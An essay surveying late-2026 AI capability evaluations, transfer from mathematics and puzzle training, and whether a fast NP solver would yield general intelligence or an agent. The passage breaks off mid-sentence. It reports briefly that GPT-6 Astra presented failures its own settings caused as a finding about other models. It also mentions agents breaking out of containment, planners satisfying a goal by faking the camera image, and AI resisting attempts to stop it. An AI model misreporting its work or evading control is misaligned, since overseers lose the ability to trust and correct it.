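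Epoch AI graded the models' work against the requirements it would set for an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

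A model can have a fairly high average score and still produce almost no acceptable work. If a task has ten requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, it meets all ten about 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why improvements near the top of the scale matter so much.

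*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of tests in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

The 17-point gap is surprising because the two leading models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The index combines many tests, most of which have easily graded answers. It is useful for identifying which models are near the top, but in this case it gave little indication of which of the two would do better work at Epoch AI.

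Most of the faults were errors of judgement. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own mistake had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a chart with too much information. In November, models working on research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

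That last fault makes it harder to repeat the success in mathematics elsewhere. If a model can't recognise the better of two reports, having it write 300 and choose the best won't help much.

Epoch AI's finding that no task met the standard also depends partly on how it chose the tasks. It dropped one that involved making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models can't do will remain. The kinds of tasks that remain are more useful evidence. According to Hong and colleagues, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or learning a style from examples.

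The sample is also small and comes from one research organisation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and audio. It measures how often human graders consider an AI's work on a real freelance project at least as good as a paid professional's. When the test first appeared, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, partly because the software around the models had improved. Progress has been fast, but these models still failed at most of the projects at a time when language models were beginning to solve famous open problems.

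### Do better mathematicians make better programmers?

Mathematics and programming have a lot in common, so they are a natural place to look for skills that go together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down Epoch AI's index by subject:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

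GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, law, finance and chip design. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed a similar pattern, coming first overall but doing badly at software engineering.

These differences are among the very best models, all of which are much better at both mathematics and programming than the models of a few years ago. That shared improvement fits the strong general factor in benchmark scores. But a lead in mathematics is not enough to predict a lead in programming, let alone in chart design.

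Games give some evidence of breadth. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest level, the best model won only 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. The game is almost a decade old, and the models' training data probably included a great deal about it, so Epoch AI also ran tests on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest level, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95%. Some of the models' ability evidently carries over to a newer game, but they are far from superhuman at it.

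### Experiments on transfer

To find out whether training in mathematics improves other skills, researchers can train a copy of a model on a single kind of task and see what else changes. Comparing finished models can't show this, because developers train them on many subjects at once.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by testing more than 20 publicly available models that developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had not made similar gains in other fields. But the developers had used different data and methods, so this comparison couldn't show why.

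The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which they were trained to reproduce worked solutions from another model. Others learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost general abilities.

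Part of the advantage of reinforcement learning may be that it does less damage to existing skills. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match another writer's text word by word, including habits of style that have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning starts from text the model already produces and makes the successful attempts more likely. Huan and colleagues compared the models' internal activity and choice of words before and after training, and found that supervised fine-tuning had changed both much more than reinforcement learning had.

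Other researchers have trained models on puzzles and games. In *SATURN* (2025), Huanyu Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on SAT problems. SAT suits this because a program can generate as many formulas as it needs, make them gradually harder, and check every answer. The models had to solve the formulas by reasoning in text, without a SAT solver. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu, Guertler and colleagues had models play simple games against copies of themselves. One game was Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one card from a pack of three and then bet.

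| Training | Starting model | Gain on the training task | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (SATURN) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 14.0 points | 4.9 points on mathematics and programming |
| SAT (SATURN) | The same, 7 billion parameters | 28.1 points | 1.8 points on mathematics and programming |
| Kuhn poker (SPIRAL) | Qwen3-4B-Base | not comparable | 8.6% on mathematics, 8.4% on general reasoning |
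| Several games (SPIRAL) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | not comparable | 2.0% on average |

The SAT gains are increases in how often at least one of three attempts is right. The larger SATURN model improved twice as much at SAT as the smaller one but less than half as much at mathematics and programming. The largest gain in SPIRAL was in a "base" model, which had learned mainly to predict text and had little practice at reasoning through problems. Models that have already had such practice seem to gain less from puzzles.

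The SPIRAL paper identifies three habits that carried over from poker to mathematics: breaking a problem into steps, working through cases one at a time, and weighing outcomes by their probability. Having the model learn by playing against itself helped more than training another copy to imitate 25,000 games by an expert player. This agrees with Huan and colleagues' finding that models generalise better when they learn from their own attempts.

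Improvement after training on a puzzle doesn't prove that the puzzle taught the model anything. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems but gave rewards at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were for correct answers. The training apparently brought out habits the model already had. Models from other families did not improve in the same way. All the models in the table above are built on Qwen models, so some of their gains may have the same cause, although a later version of the SPIRAL paper also reports gains for Llama models.

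What a model learned earlier also seems to determine which skills improve through training in other fields. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning in six fields. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text they first learn from, even when the reinforcement learning was in another field. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when they practised those tasks directly.

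These results are more encouraging than those of the chess studies, in which lessons did not improve schoolchildren's mathematics. One possible reason is that a language model reasons in writing about both poker and algebra, so a habit such as checking each case is useful in both. But most of these experiments tested for improvement only on other problems with definite answers. None tested whether a model that practises SAT gets better at designing an experiment or noticing that its own result is wrong. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and date from 2025, so the size of the effect could be quite different in today's leading models.

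### How observers interpret the results

Aaronson takes the mathematical results as a sign that a radical change has begun. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic about AI was when agents broke out of containment and AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and Aaronson objects to people who now choose a new sign to wait for. Aaronson thinks an honest sceptic from 2006 would conclude from the news of 2026 that "the wild prophecies have come true".

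This is a good argument against people who keep changing their criteria after machines meet them. It is weaker as an argument about what the results mean, because the sceptics of 2006 could have picked the wrong sign of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that people once regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect and changed their minds after machines mastered it. People were right to do so, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Mathematics is a better sign than chess was, mainly because models related to the ones that solve mathematics problems can also write software and do office work.

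In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) draws almost the opposite conclusion. Frank calls the results a real achievement but points out that people chose the problems and supplied the history of work on them. Frank thinks mathematics, like chess, was always vulnerable to machines because it has formal rules. Scientists in other fields have to learn from experiments and from a messy physical world, and Frank expects AI's lack of experience of that world to hold it back there.

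The Navier–Stokes proof supports Frank's point about background, since it relied on an approach people had developed. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and doctoral students often get their problems from a supervisor. The comparison with chess is less convincing. Leech and colleagues note that five years earlier all AI systems struggled with simple arithmetic problems written for schoolchildren. Those problems had formal rules too, so formality alone can't explain why models succeed now. Frank's points about experiments and understanding are stronger. Experimental tests are slow and expensive, and an open letter from leading mathematicians, which Frank quotes, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual insight.

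In a December 2025 post on the social network Mastodon, the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that current tools could achieve genuine artificial general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He meant an ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which might include brute force, luck, or tricks from the training data. Cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people, but Tao thought an AI could have one without the other.

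Tao wrote this well before the Navier–Stokes proof. His claim is about how models find their answers, so a longer list of solved problems doesn't refute it. The zeta function paper is consistent with his claim, since it presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But human mathematicians also make many advances by combining existing methods, and it is hard to say how broad cleverness must be to count as intelligence. Epoch AI's results are better evidence for Tao's distinction. A model that finds good answers by trying many things and checking them should do worse when it can't check them, which is roughly what happened.

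Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect both the proofs and the failures. They distinguish "familiar" intelligence, with a humanlike pattern of strengths and weaknesses, from "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make. They predicted in February 2026 that even the most capable AI systems would sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. On this view, GPT-6 Astra's record in mathematics stands even though it misread its own experiment, but users still need to check the experiments it runs.

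This account fits almost any uneven set of results, but it doesn't predict which abilities will lag or for how long. The pattern in late 2026 is more specific, with models doing best where they can test their answers and their remaining faults becoming harder to spot. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 comes close to matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. The gaps Mollick still finds are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

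## Would a fast solver for every NP problem amount to general intelligence?

A chess engine's speed is of little use outside chess, but people can rewrite any problem in NP as a SAT formula. If a program could solve every such formula quickly, including the pigeonhole and random ones that defeat today's solvers, its speed would be much better evidence of intelligence than a chess engine's. Nobody has such a program, and its existence would mean that P equals NP. Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that nearly all experts assume P does not equal NP. Still, imagining such a program helps show which parts of intelligence are search problems.

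### Proofs, patterns and plans

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every possibility is hopeless, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of just 1,000 binary digits. With a fast SAT solver, the search would go like this:

1. Choose a formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, and a maximum length n.
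2. Write a formula whose variables record which symbol is at each of the n positions.
3. Add clauses requiring every line to be an axiom or to follow from earlier lines by one of the system's rules, and the last line to be the statement.
4. Run the solver. Any solution spells out a proof. If there is no solution, the statement has no proof that short.

Gödel thought that a fast enough method would let machines replace "the mental effort of the mathematician" on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

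That exception matters because a statement can have an enormously long proof in one system and a very short one in a slightly stronger system, as one participant pointed out in *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. (3-SAT is the version of SAT with three entries in each clause, and it is also NP-complete.) Mathematicians therefore need to choose good systems as well as search within them. No computable formula limits the length of a theorem's shortest proof, so the solver could also miss a proof if n is too small. Another participant wasn't worried about this, and had no interest in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis longer than 10,000 pages.

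The solver could also find patterns in data. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, such as "and", "or" and "not", that turns a string of binary digits into an output. Suppose we have a list of inputs with their correct outputs, and want a circuit with at most s gates that gets them all right. In the formula for this search, some variables represent each gate's type and inputs, and others represent its value on each example. The clauses make these values agree with the wiring and make the last gate match the correct output. Starting with one gate and raising s until the solver finds a circuit gives the smallest one that fits.

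A participant in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of the numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and the next hundred in the series. The smallest circuit that produces them would use the rule that each number is the sum of the previous two, instead of storing the whole list. The solver would have found that rule without anyone thinking about it.

To make plans, the solver needs a model, a circuit that calculates the next state of the world from the current state and an action. The formula contains one copy of the circuit for each time step, with each copy's output feeding into the next. Additional clauses fix the starting state and require the final state to meet the goal, and the solver chooses the actions. For a 10,000-gate model and a 1,000-step plan, the copies contain 10 million gates, which take up to about 30 million clauses to encode. Solvers already handle some industrial formulas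 with millions of variables, so the length alone isn't prohibitive.

### Why a small circuit predicts new data

A circuit that fits old data may still be wrong about new data, since it might only have memorised the answers. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives a standard proof that this is unlikely if the circuit is small enough relative to the amount of data.

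Call a circuit bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad circuit has a chance of less than 1 − ε of being right about one random example. Its chance of being right about m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^ℓ circuits with descriptions of ℓ bits, so the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is at most:

2^ℓ × e^(−εm)

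To keep this below some small probability δ, we need:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

Suppose the circuit takes 10,000 bits to describe, we'll accept errors in 1% of new cases, and we want at most a one in 1,000 chance of getting a circuit with a higher error rate. Then ℓ = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, and about 694,000 examples are enough. The length of the circuit's description accounts for almost all of them. Cutting the risk to one in a million would take only about 700 more examples, whereas doubling the description's length would almost double the total.

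If each of the 694,000 correct outputs is a single yes or no, writing them all down takes 694,000 bits. A circuit that reproduces them all from the inputs and can be described in 10,000 bits compresses them to about a seventieth of that length, which would be almost impossible if there were no pattern.

The proof assumes that a small enough circuit exists and that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Share prices might meet neither assumption. A LessWrong participant predicted that if several traders got fast solvers at once, the patterns in past prices would disappear, because the traders' purchases would change the market.

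### From easy search problems to prediction

Goldberg and colleagues also describe what would follow from a weaker assumption, that every NP problem has an efficient algorithm that is right on almost all typical inputs. It could still fail on rare, difficult ones. They compare five kinds of learning, from the most demanding to the least:

| Kind of learning | What the learner gets | What it must do |
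|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The start of a sequence | Give roughly the right probabilities for what comes next |
| Distribution learning | Independent samples | Build a program that generates similar ones |
| Agnostic learning | Examples with labels that may be unreliable | Predict labels almost as well as the best small circuit |
| PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning | Examples labelled by an unknown circuit, and the circuit's answers to inputs the learner chooses | Predict nearly all new labels |
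| Heuristic learning | Examples labelled by a randomly generated circuit | Do slightly better than guessing, on average |

If NP problems are easy on average, then an efficient program can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. This works for every string, not just typical ones. A learner can use these estimates to extrapolate, giving more weight to continuations that a short program could have produced, because a short explanation that fits the data is less likely to fit by accident.

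This idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, which ignored computing time. If an unknown program of s bits generates the sequence, the total error of Solomonoff's predictions, measured in bits, is at most roughly s, however long the sequence continues. The average error per prediction therefore shrinks towards zero. Nobody can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because no program can always find the shortest description of a string. The recent result shows that an efficient version would work if NP problems were easy on average, provided that the source is an efficient program.

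The other four kinds of learning follow from extrapolation. For example, a learner with a set of independent samples can join them into a sequence and extrapolate it. Since the samples are independent, the continuation is another sample from the same source, so the extrapolator serves as a program that generates new samples.

"Efficient" is a generous word here. For a source of s bits that produces blocks of n bits, the proven method needs a sequence of roughly this many blocks:

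n² × s / (ε⁶ × δ⁵)

In this formula, ε is the permitted error in the probabilities and δ is the fraction of positions at which the learner may do worse. With a 1,000-bit source, one-bit blocks and both tolerances at 0.1, the learner needs about 100 trillion observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldberg and colleagues list reducing the requirement to about s/(ε²δ), which would be a million observations in this example, as an open problem.

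Nobody knows whether, conversely, an efficient way of estimating the lengths of shortest programs would make all NP problems easy, even on average. If it would not, machines could find patterns easily but still struggle to make plans.

### Why secure cryptography rules out a universal learner

A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Given a typical output, no efficient program can find an input that produces it, except with a tiny probability. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example. A computer can do it quickly, but no known method for ordinary computers can quickly recover the primes from the product. Much of the cryptography on the internet depends on this difficulty.

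A one-way function is fast to compute but has no fast method of reversal. Reversing any function that is fast to compute is a search problem in NP, as is finding the key to an encrypted message. A fast solver for every NP problem could therefore reverse all such functions, so if one-way functions exist, no such solver does.

They would also rule out all five kinds of learning. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom function, which turns inputs into bits using a secret key. Anyone with the key can calculate the bits quickly, but no efficient program without it can tell them from coin tosses.

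Suppose somebody has a program for heuristic learning, the least demanding kind. They give it some inputs and outputs from an unknown function and ask it to predict the output for a new input. If the function is truly random, the program will be right half the time, because the earlier outputs contain no information about the new one. If the function is pseudorandom, the program will be right slightly more often, say 51% of the time. Over 100,000 trials, that means about 51,000 correct predictions instead of about 50,000, a gap more than six times the usual random variation. The program can thus tell a pseudorandom function from a random one, which should be impossible if the cryptography is secure. Each of the other four kinds of learning would make heuristic learning possible, so secure cryptography rules them out too.

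AI models found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography in 2026, but breaking particular systems doesn't show that one-way functions don't exist.

All of this is consistent with the success of machine learning. The five kinds of learning have to work for every small circuit, including those designed to hide their patterns, but photographs and sentences don't come from sources like that. People learn languages without being able to break codes in their heads, so general intelligence doesn't require universal learning. A fast NP solver would go well beyond human ability in this respect.

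### Are a model and a plan enough?

The participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether a fast solver would make it easy to build an intelligent machine. One argued that a machine could act intelligently by using the solver on just two kinds of problem. The first is to find a model below a certain size that reproduces the machine's observations to within a certain error, which amounts to learning. The second is to find actions that, according to that model, would bring about a chosen outcome within a certain number of steps, which amounts to planning. This participant also thought that the solver would make a dangerous AI much easier to build than a safe one.

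Another participant replied that the solver would help only with precisely defined questions. Since nobody can define intelligence rigorously, the participant argued, nobody could ask the solver for it, and the builders would have to specify the right output for every input they cared about.

cplxphil (2009), in *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem*, had a similar doubt. Lance Fortnow had written that if P equalled NP, learning would become easy and computers would be nearly perfect at vision and at understanding and translating language. cplxphil asked how this could be so, since finding a general method for vision or language didn't seem to be a problem in NP.

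The objection fails for learning, because labelled examples can take the place of a definition. "See well" is too vague to be a problem in NP, but "find the smallest circuit that gives the right label for each of these million photographs" is precise. The builders don't have to specify every output, because a small circuit that fits the examples will usually be right about new photographs of the same kind.

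The objection is stronger for planning, because the machine needs a precise test of whether it has reached its goal. Some goals are easy to test, such as a larger bank balance or a win at chess. Others depend on concepts the model may not contain in any recognisable form. A small circuit that predicts what a camera will see has no gate labelled "paperclip" or "healthy patient". Its builders could instead define success by the camera's image, but then holding a picture of a healthy patient in front of the camera would also count.

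A machine that asked both kinds of question would meet much of the usual definition of general intelligence, since it could learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. It would be most reliable at tasks with plenty of data and a clear test of success. But the intelligence would belong to the whole system rather than the solver alone, because somebody would still have to write the program that collects observations, turns them into formulas and carries out the plans. That program might be quite short, which is why a fast solver for every NP problem would be a much larger step toward general intelligence than a faster chess engine.

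### What the solver couldn't supply

The solver can't create data. If each example is a clinical trial or a major earthquake, it could take centuries to collect 694,000 of them. Experts often know enough about a subject to learn from far fewer examples, and a machine could too if its builders gave it the results of earlier learning, but that learning also required someone to make observations.

A model's errors are also a bigger problem for planning than for prediction. A circuit with a 1% error rate is wrong in about one ordinary case in 100, but a planner searches a vast number of action sequences for one that the circuit predicts will succeed, and the one it finds might look successful only because the circuit is wrong about it. The machine could correct the mistake by trying the plan, adding the result to its data and fitting a new circuit, but only as fast as events in the real world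 allow.

Another gap is planning against an opponent. Chess does not translate neatly into SAT because moves and replies alternate, and computer scientists think this alternation puts such games beyond NP when the board can grow without limit.

An efficient algorithm for SAT would still help with short contests. Suppose we want a move that the opponent cannot refute. Whether a refutation exists is a problem in NP, so the algorithm can answer it quickly. Because we can now check any move quickly, finding one that cannot be refuted is also a problem in NP, and the same algorithm can solve it. Each extra layer of moves and replies works the same way, but the running time rises steeply. If each layer squares it, ten layers take about n¹⁰²⁴ steps.

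An agent that can predict a particular opponent has an easier task than one that must beat every possible opponent. It can include the opponent's replies in its model and search for a plan that beats that opponent, which is a problem in NP. A general or a salesperson might care more about finding such a plan than about finding a strategy that always wins.

### When polynomial time is too long

A proof that P equals NP might not give anyone a useful solver, because the running time of an "efficient" algorithm could be an enormous power of the input's length. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would need 10²⁰⁰⁰ steps for an input of length 100. Aaronson gives the example of an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which is officially inefficient but would be much faster in practice than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

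Even a polynomial-time solver with small exponents can be too slow to use. Suppose that translating the search for a million-symbol proof into SAT gives a formula whose length is the square of the proof's, and that the solver's running time is the square of the formula's length. The search then takes 10²⁴ steps, or about 30 million years at a billion steps per second.

If P equals NP, Levin's universal solver, which runs every possible program side by side, already finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist, but its enormous constant factor makes it useless in practice. A proof that P equals NP would therefore leave AI's abilities much as they were if it didn't come with a better algorithm.

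Polynomial-time algorithms often turn out to be practical, and researchers can improve a slow one once they know it exists. But they are a long way from finding even a slow one for NP-complete problems. In the comments on *NP-complete Problems and Physics* (2019), Aaronson considers the circuit version of SAT, where the obvious method takes about 2ⁿ steps with n variables. A method that took 1.99ⁿ steps would be revolutionary, although with 100 variables it would save only about 39% of the work.

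### P versus NP in December 2026

Fortnow (2009) joked in *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* that the whole article could have been two words, "Still open." The problem is still open in December 2026, although AI has settled a closely related question.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply numbers. It concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger square tables, both combine all the products that use one number from each row and each column, but the determinant subtracts half of these products while the permanent adds them all.

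The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute, because they allow shortcuts that a small circuit can use. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no small circuits. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum size of roughly e raised to the power (log n)^(4/3), where n is the number of rows. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n, but much more slowly than 2ⁿ, which is about the size of the best known circuits.

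Researchers had seen the VP ≠ VNP problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, but solving it doesn't settle P ≠ NP. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that a circuit of additions and multiplications has to give the right formula for every possible set of numbers. An ordinary computer only has to handle strings of zeros and ones and can manipulate them in any way, which allows more shortcuts. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade as saying that P versus NP would still need new mathematical methods.

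### Would a proof that P ≠ NP limit AI?

Some people have argued that hard problems will keep AI from becoming much more capable than people. The writer Ramez Naam pointed out that many important problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, become exponentially harder as they grow, and he thought that designing intelligent machines might be similar. Even if the difficulty rose only with the square of the machine's intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, because a designer with twice the ability can solve a problem only √2 (about 1.4) times as large, and 1.4 is 70% of 2.

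This calculation assumes that a team with an ability of 1 can only build an AI with an intelligence of 1, which contradicts the example, where that team builds one with an intelligence of 2. If we double the formula's output to match the example, the AI's successor has an intelligence of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The next has about 3.4, and later ones approach 4. Naam is right that this kind of difficulty would make the gains shrink, but each machine would still be better than the last.

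The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that Naam's argument also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a capable AI could acquire more. Gwern's main objection is that results about computational complexity usually concern exact answers in the worst case. An AI can often manage with less:

- **Typical cases.** Practical problems are often much easier than the worst ones. Researchers have found the exact shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities, although the number of possible routes is astronomical.
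- **Approximate answers.** By 2007, researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from removing the rest.
- **Easier versions of the problem.** A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow markings on the floor.

Chess and Go are also hard in the sense Naam's argument requires, at least on boards of unlimited size, but computers play both better than people do. The mathematical results of 2026 are a stronger example. Finding short proofs is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can find all of them. AI models have still proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, including VP ≠ VNP.

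Typical cases aren't always easy, because cryptographers design some problems so that almost every case is hard. When people say that SAT solvers work so well that P might as well equal NP, Aaronson asks why they aren't rich from mining Bitcoin, which requires solving a search problem of this kind. One commenter objected that the SAT formula for Bitcoin mining would have a few million clauses. With three million, even an n³-step algorithm would need more than 800 years at a billion steps per second. But SAT solvers handle many industrial formulas of that size, so the Bitcoin example still shows that length isn't what makes a formula hard.

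A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore confirm that some problems are out of reach for both AI and people. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson remarks that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem efficiently to defeat humanity, and that they would only need rules of thumb that work better than ours. We can't tell from complexity theory how much better than human methods such rules could be.

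## Is a fast solver an agent?

A SAT solver receives one formula, returns one answer and stops, which is not what people usually mean by an agent. But it also finds solutions that random guessing would almost never find. Outside computers, such precise results usually come from people or animals pursuing goals, so people may be tempted to conclude that the solver "wants" to satisfy the formula and to worry about what else it might want.

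Definitions alone won't settle whether a fast solver is an agent, so it helps more to look at how these programs work and what their outputs can affect. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that Wooldridge and Jennings were already complaining in 1995 that no definition of "agent" satisfied everyone. Their own "weak" definition requires an agent to take the initiative, which a SAT solver never does.

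### Searching and steering

The alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimisation in *Selection vs Control*. In selection, a process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep the best, and only the final output matters. In control, a process gets a single run through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can fly only one path, and every turn changes where it can go next.

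A SAT solver does selection. It can guess a value, run into a contradiction and undo the guess without affecting anything outside the computer. A thermostat does control, since it measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off without comparing alternatives. A chess engine does both. It can't take back a move in a real game, but before each move it examines a vast number of positions that may never occur. Demski says the best way we know to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, and he thinks such a system is clearly agent-like. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a chess program that searches far ahead a "consequentialist" over a narrow domain, meaning that it chooses moves by their predicted consequences.

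A search can only do as well as its model of the world allows. A chess engine models the board and the rules but not its power supply, so it can find the best move and still lose if someone unplugs the computer. A SAT solver models only the formula it is given.

A SAT solver also involves a little control. Each guess uses processing time that the solver can't get back, so it matters which variable it tries next. Demski notes that powerful searches generally have to make choices like this well. Programmers who make a solver faster are often improving this control, but it is aimed only at finishing the search quickly.

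Other definitions of optimisation look only at results. Under one such definition, a system is optimising for an outcome if the outcome is much better than it would be without the system. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, objected that a bottle cap would then be optimising for water to stay in the bottle. A person's liver would be optimising for that person's bank balance, because the person would earn much less without it. By the same test, a SAT solver would be optimising for a chip maker's profits, because without it the company might sell faulty chips.

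In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adds that the test can miss real optimisers. In chess, an engine might have an identical backup that takes over if it crashes. Removing the first engine wouldn't change the result of the game, even though that engine is plainly searching for a win.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues avoid these problems by basing their definition on how a system works internally. In their definition, which Demski quotes, an optimiser searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective stored within it. SAT solvers and chess engines qualify, while bottle caps and thermostats don't. Being an optimiser in this sense doesn't make a SAT solver much of an agent. Demski's missile may be the reverse case, because it could track and hit a moving target using fixed formulas rather than search.

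### What happens when somebody interferes?

Alex Flint proposes a different test in *The ground of optimization*. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to end up in one of a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the current guess with 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

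This gives a practical way to compare the three systems:

| | Disturbance it corrects | Disturbance it doesn't correct |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | Somebody changes one of its guesses | Somebody adds a false clause to the formula |
| Chess engine | The opponent makes an unexpected move | Somebody unplugs the computer |
| Thermostat | Somebody opens a window | Somebody holds a match to the sensor |

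The thermostat repeatedly makes one trivial decision, but it is the only one of the three that corrects for disturbances in the physical world. A SAT solver corrects only for changes to its own working memory, and doubling its speed would not help it handle a physical disturbance such as a power cut.

Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimising system, since a small barrier would stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier. We can also give the robot a new goal by changing a few numbers in its memory, and Flint suggests that being this easy to redirect may be part of what we mean by an agent. SAT solvers are extremely easy to redirect, because each new formula gives them a new target, but they lack the robot's ability to deal with barriers.

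People who fear losing control of an AI mostly worry about something like the robot, which would treat their attempts to stop it as another obstacle.

### When does it help to say that a program wants something?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we could often predict what a system will do without knowing what is inside it. We predict people, for example, by assuming that they have beliefs and desires and act rationally on them. Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and applied it to anything whose behaviour it helps to predict. It works well for a chess program. Somebody who can't follow the program's calculations can still predict that it will capture an undefended queen.

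*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics is the better explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, the paper uses the part of AlphaGo that suggests moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

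Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. They treat a "device" as a rule that links each situation to an action, and an "agent" as something that chooses actions to reach a goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, then:

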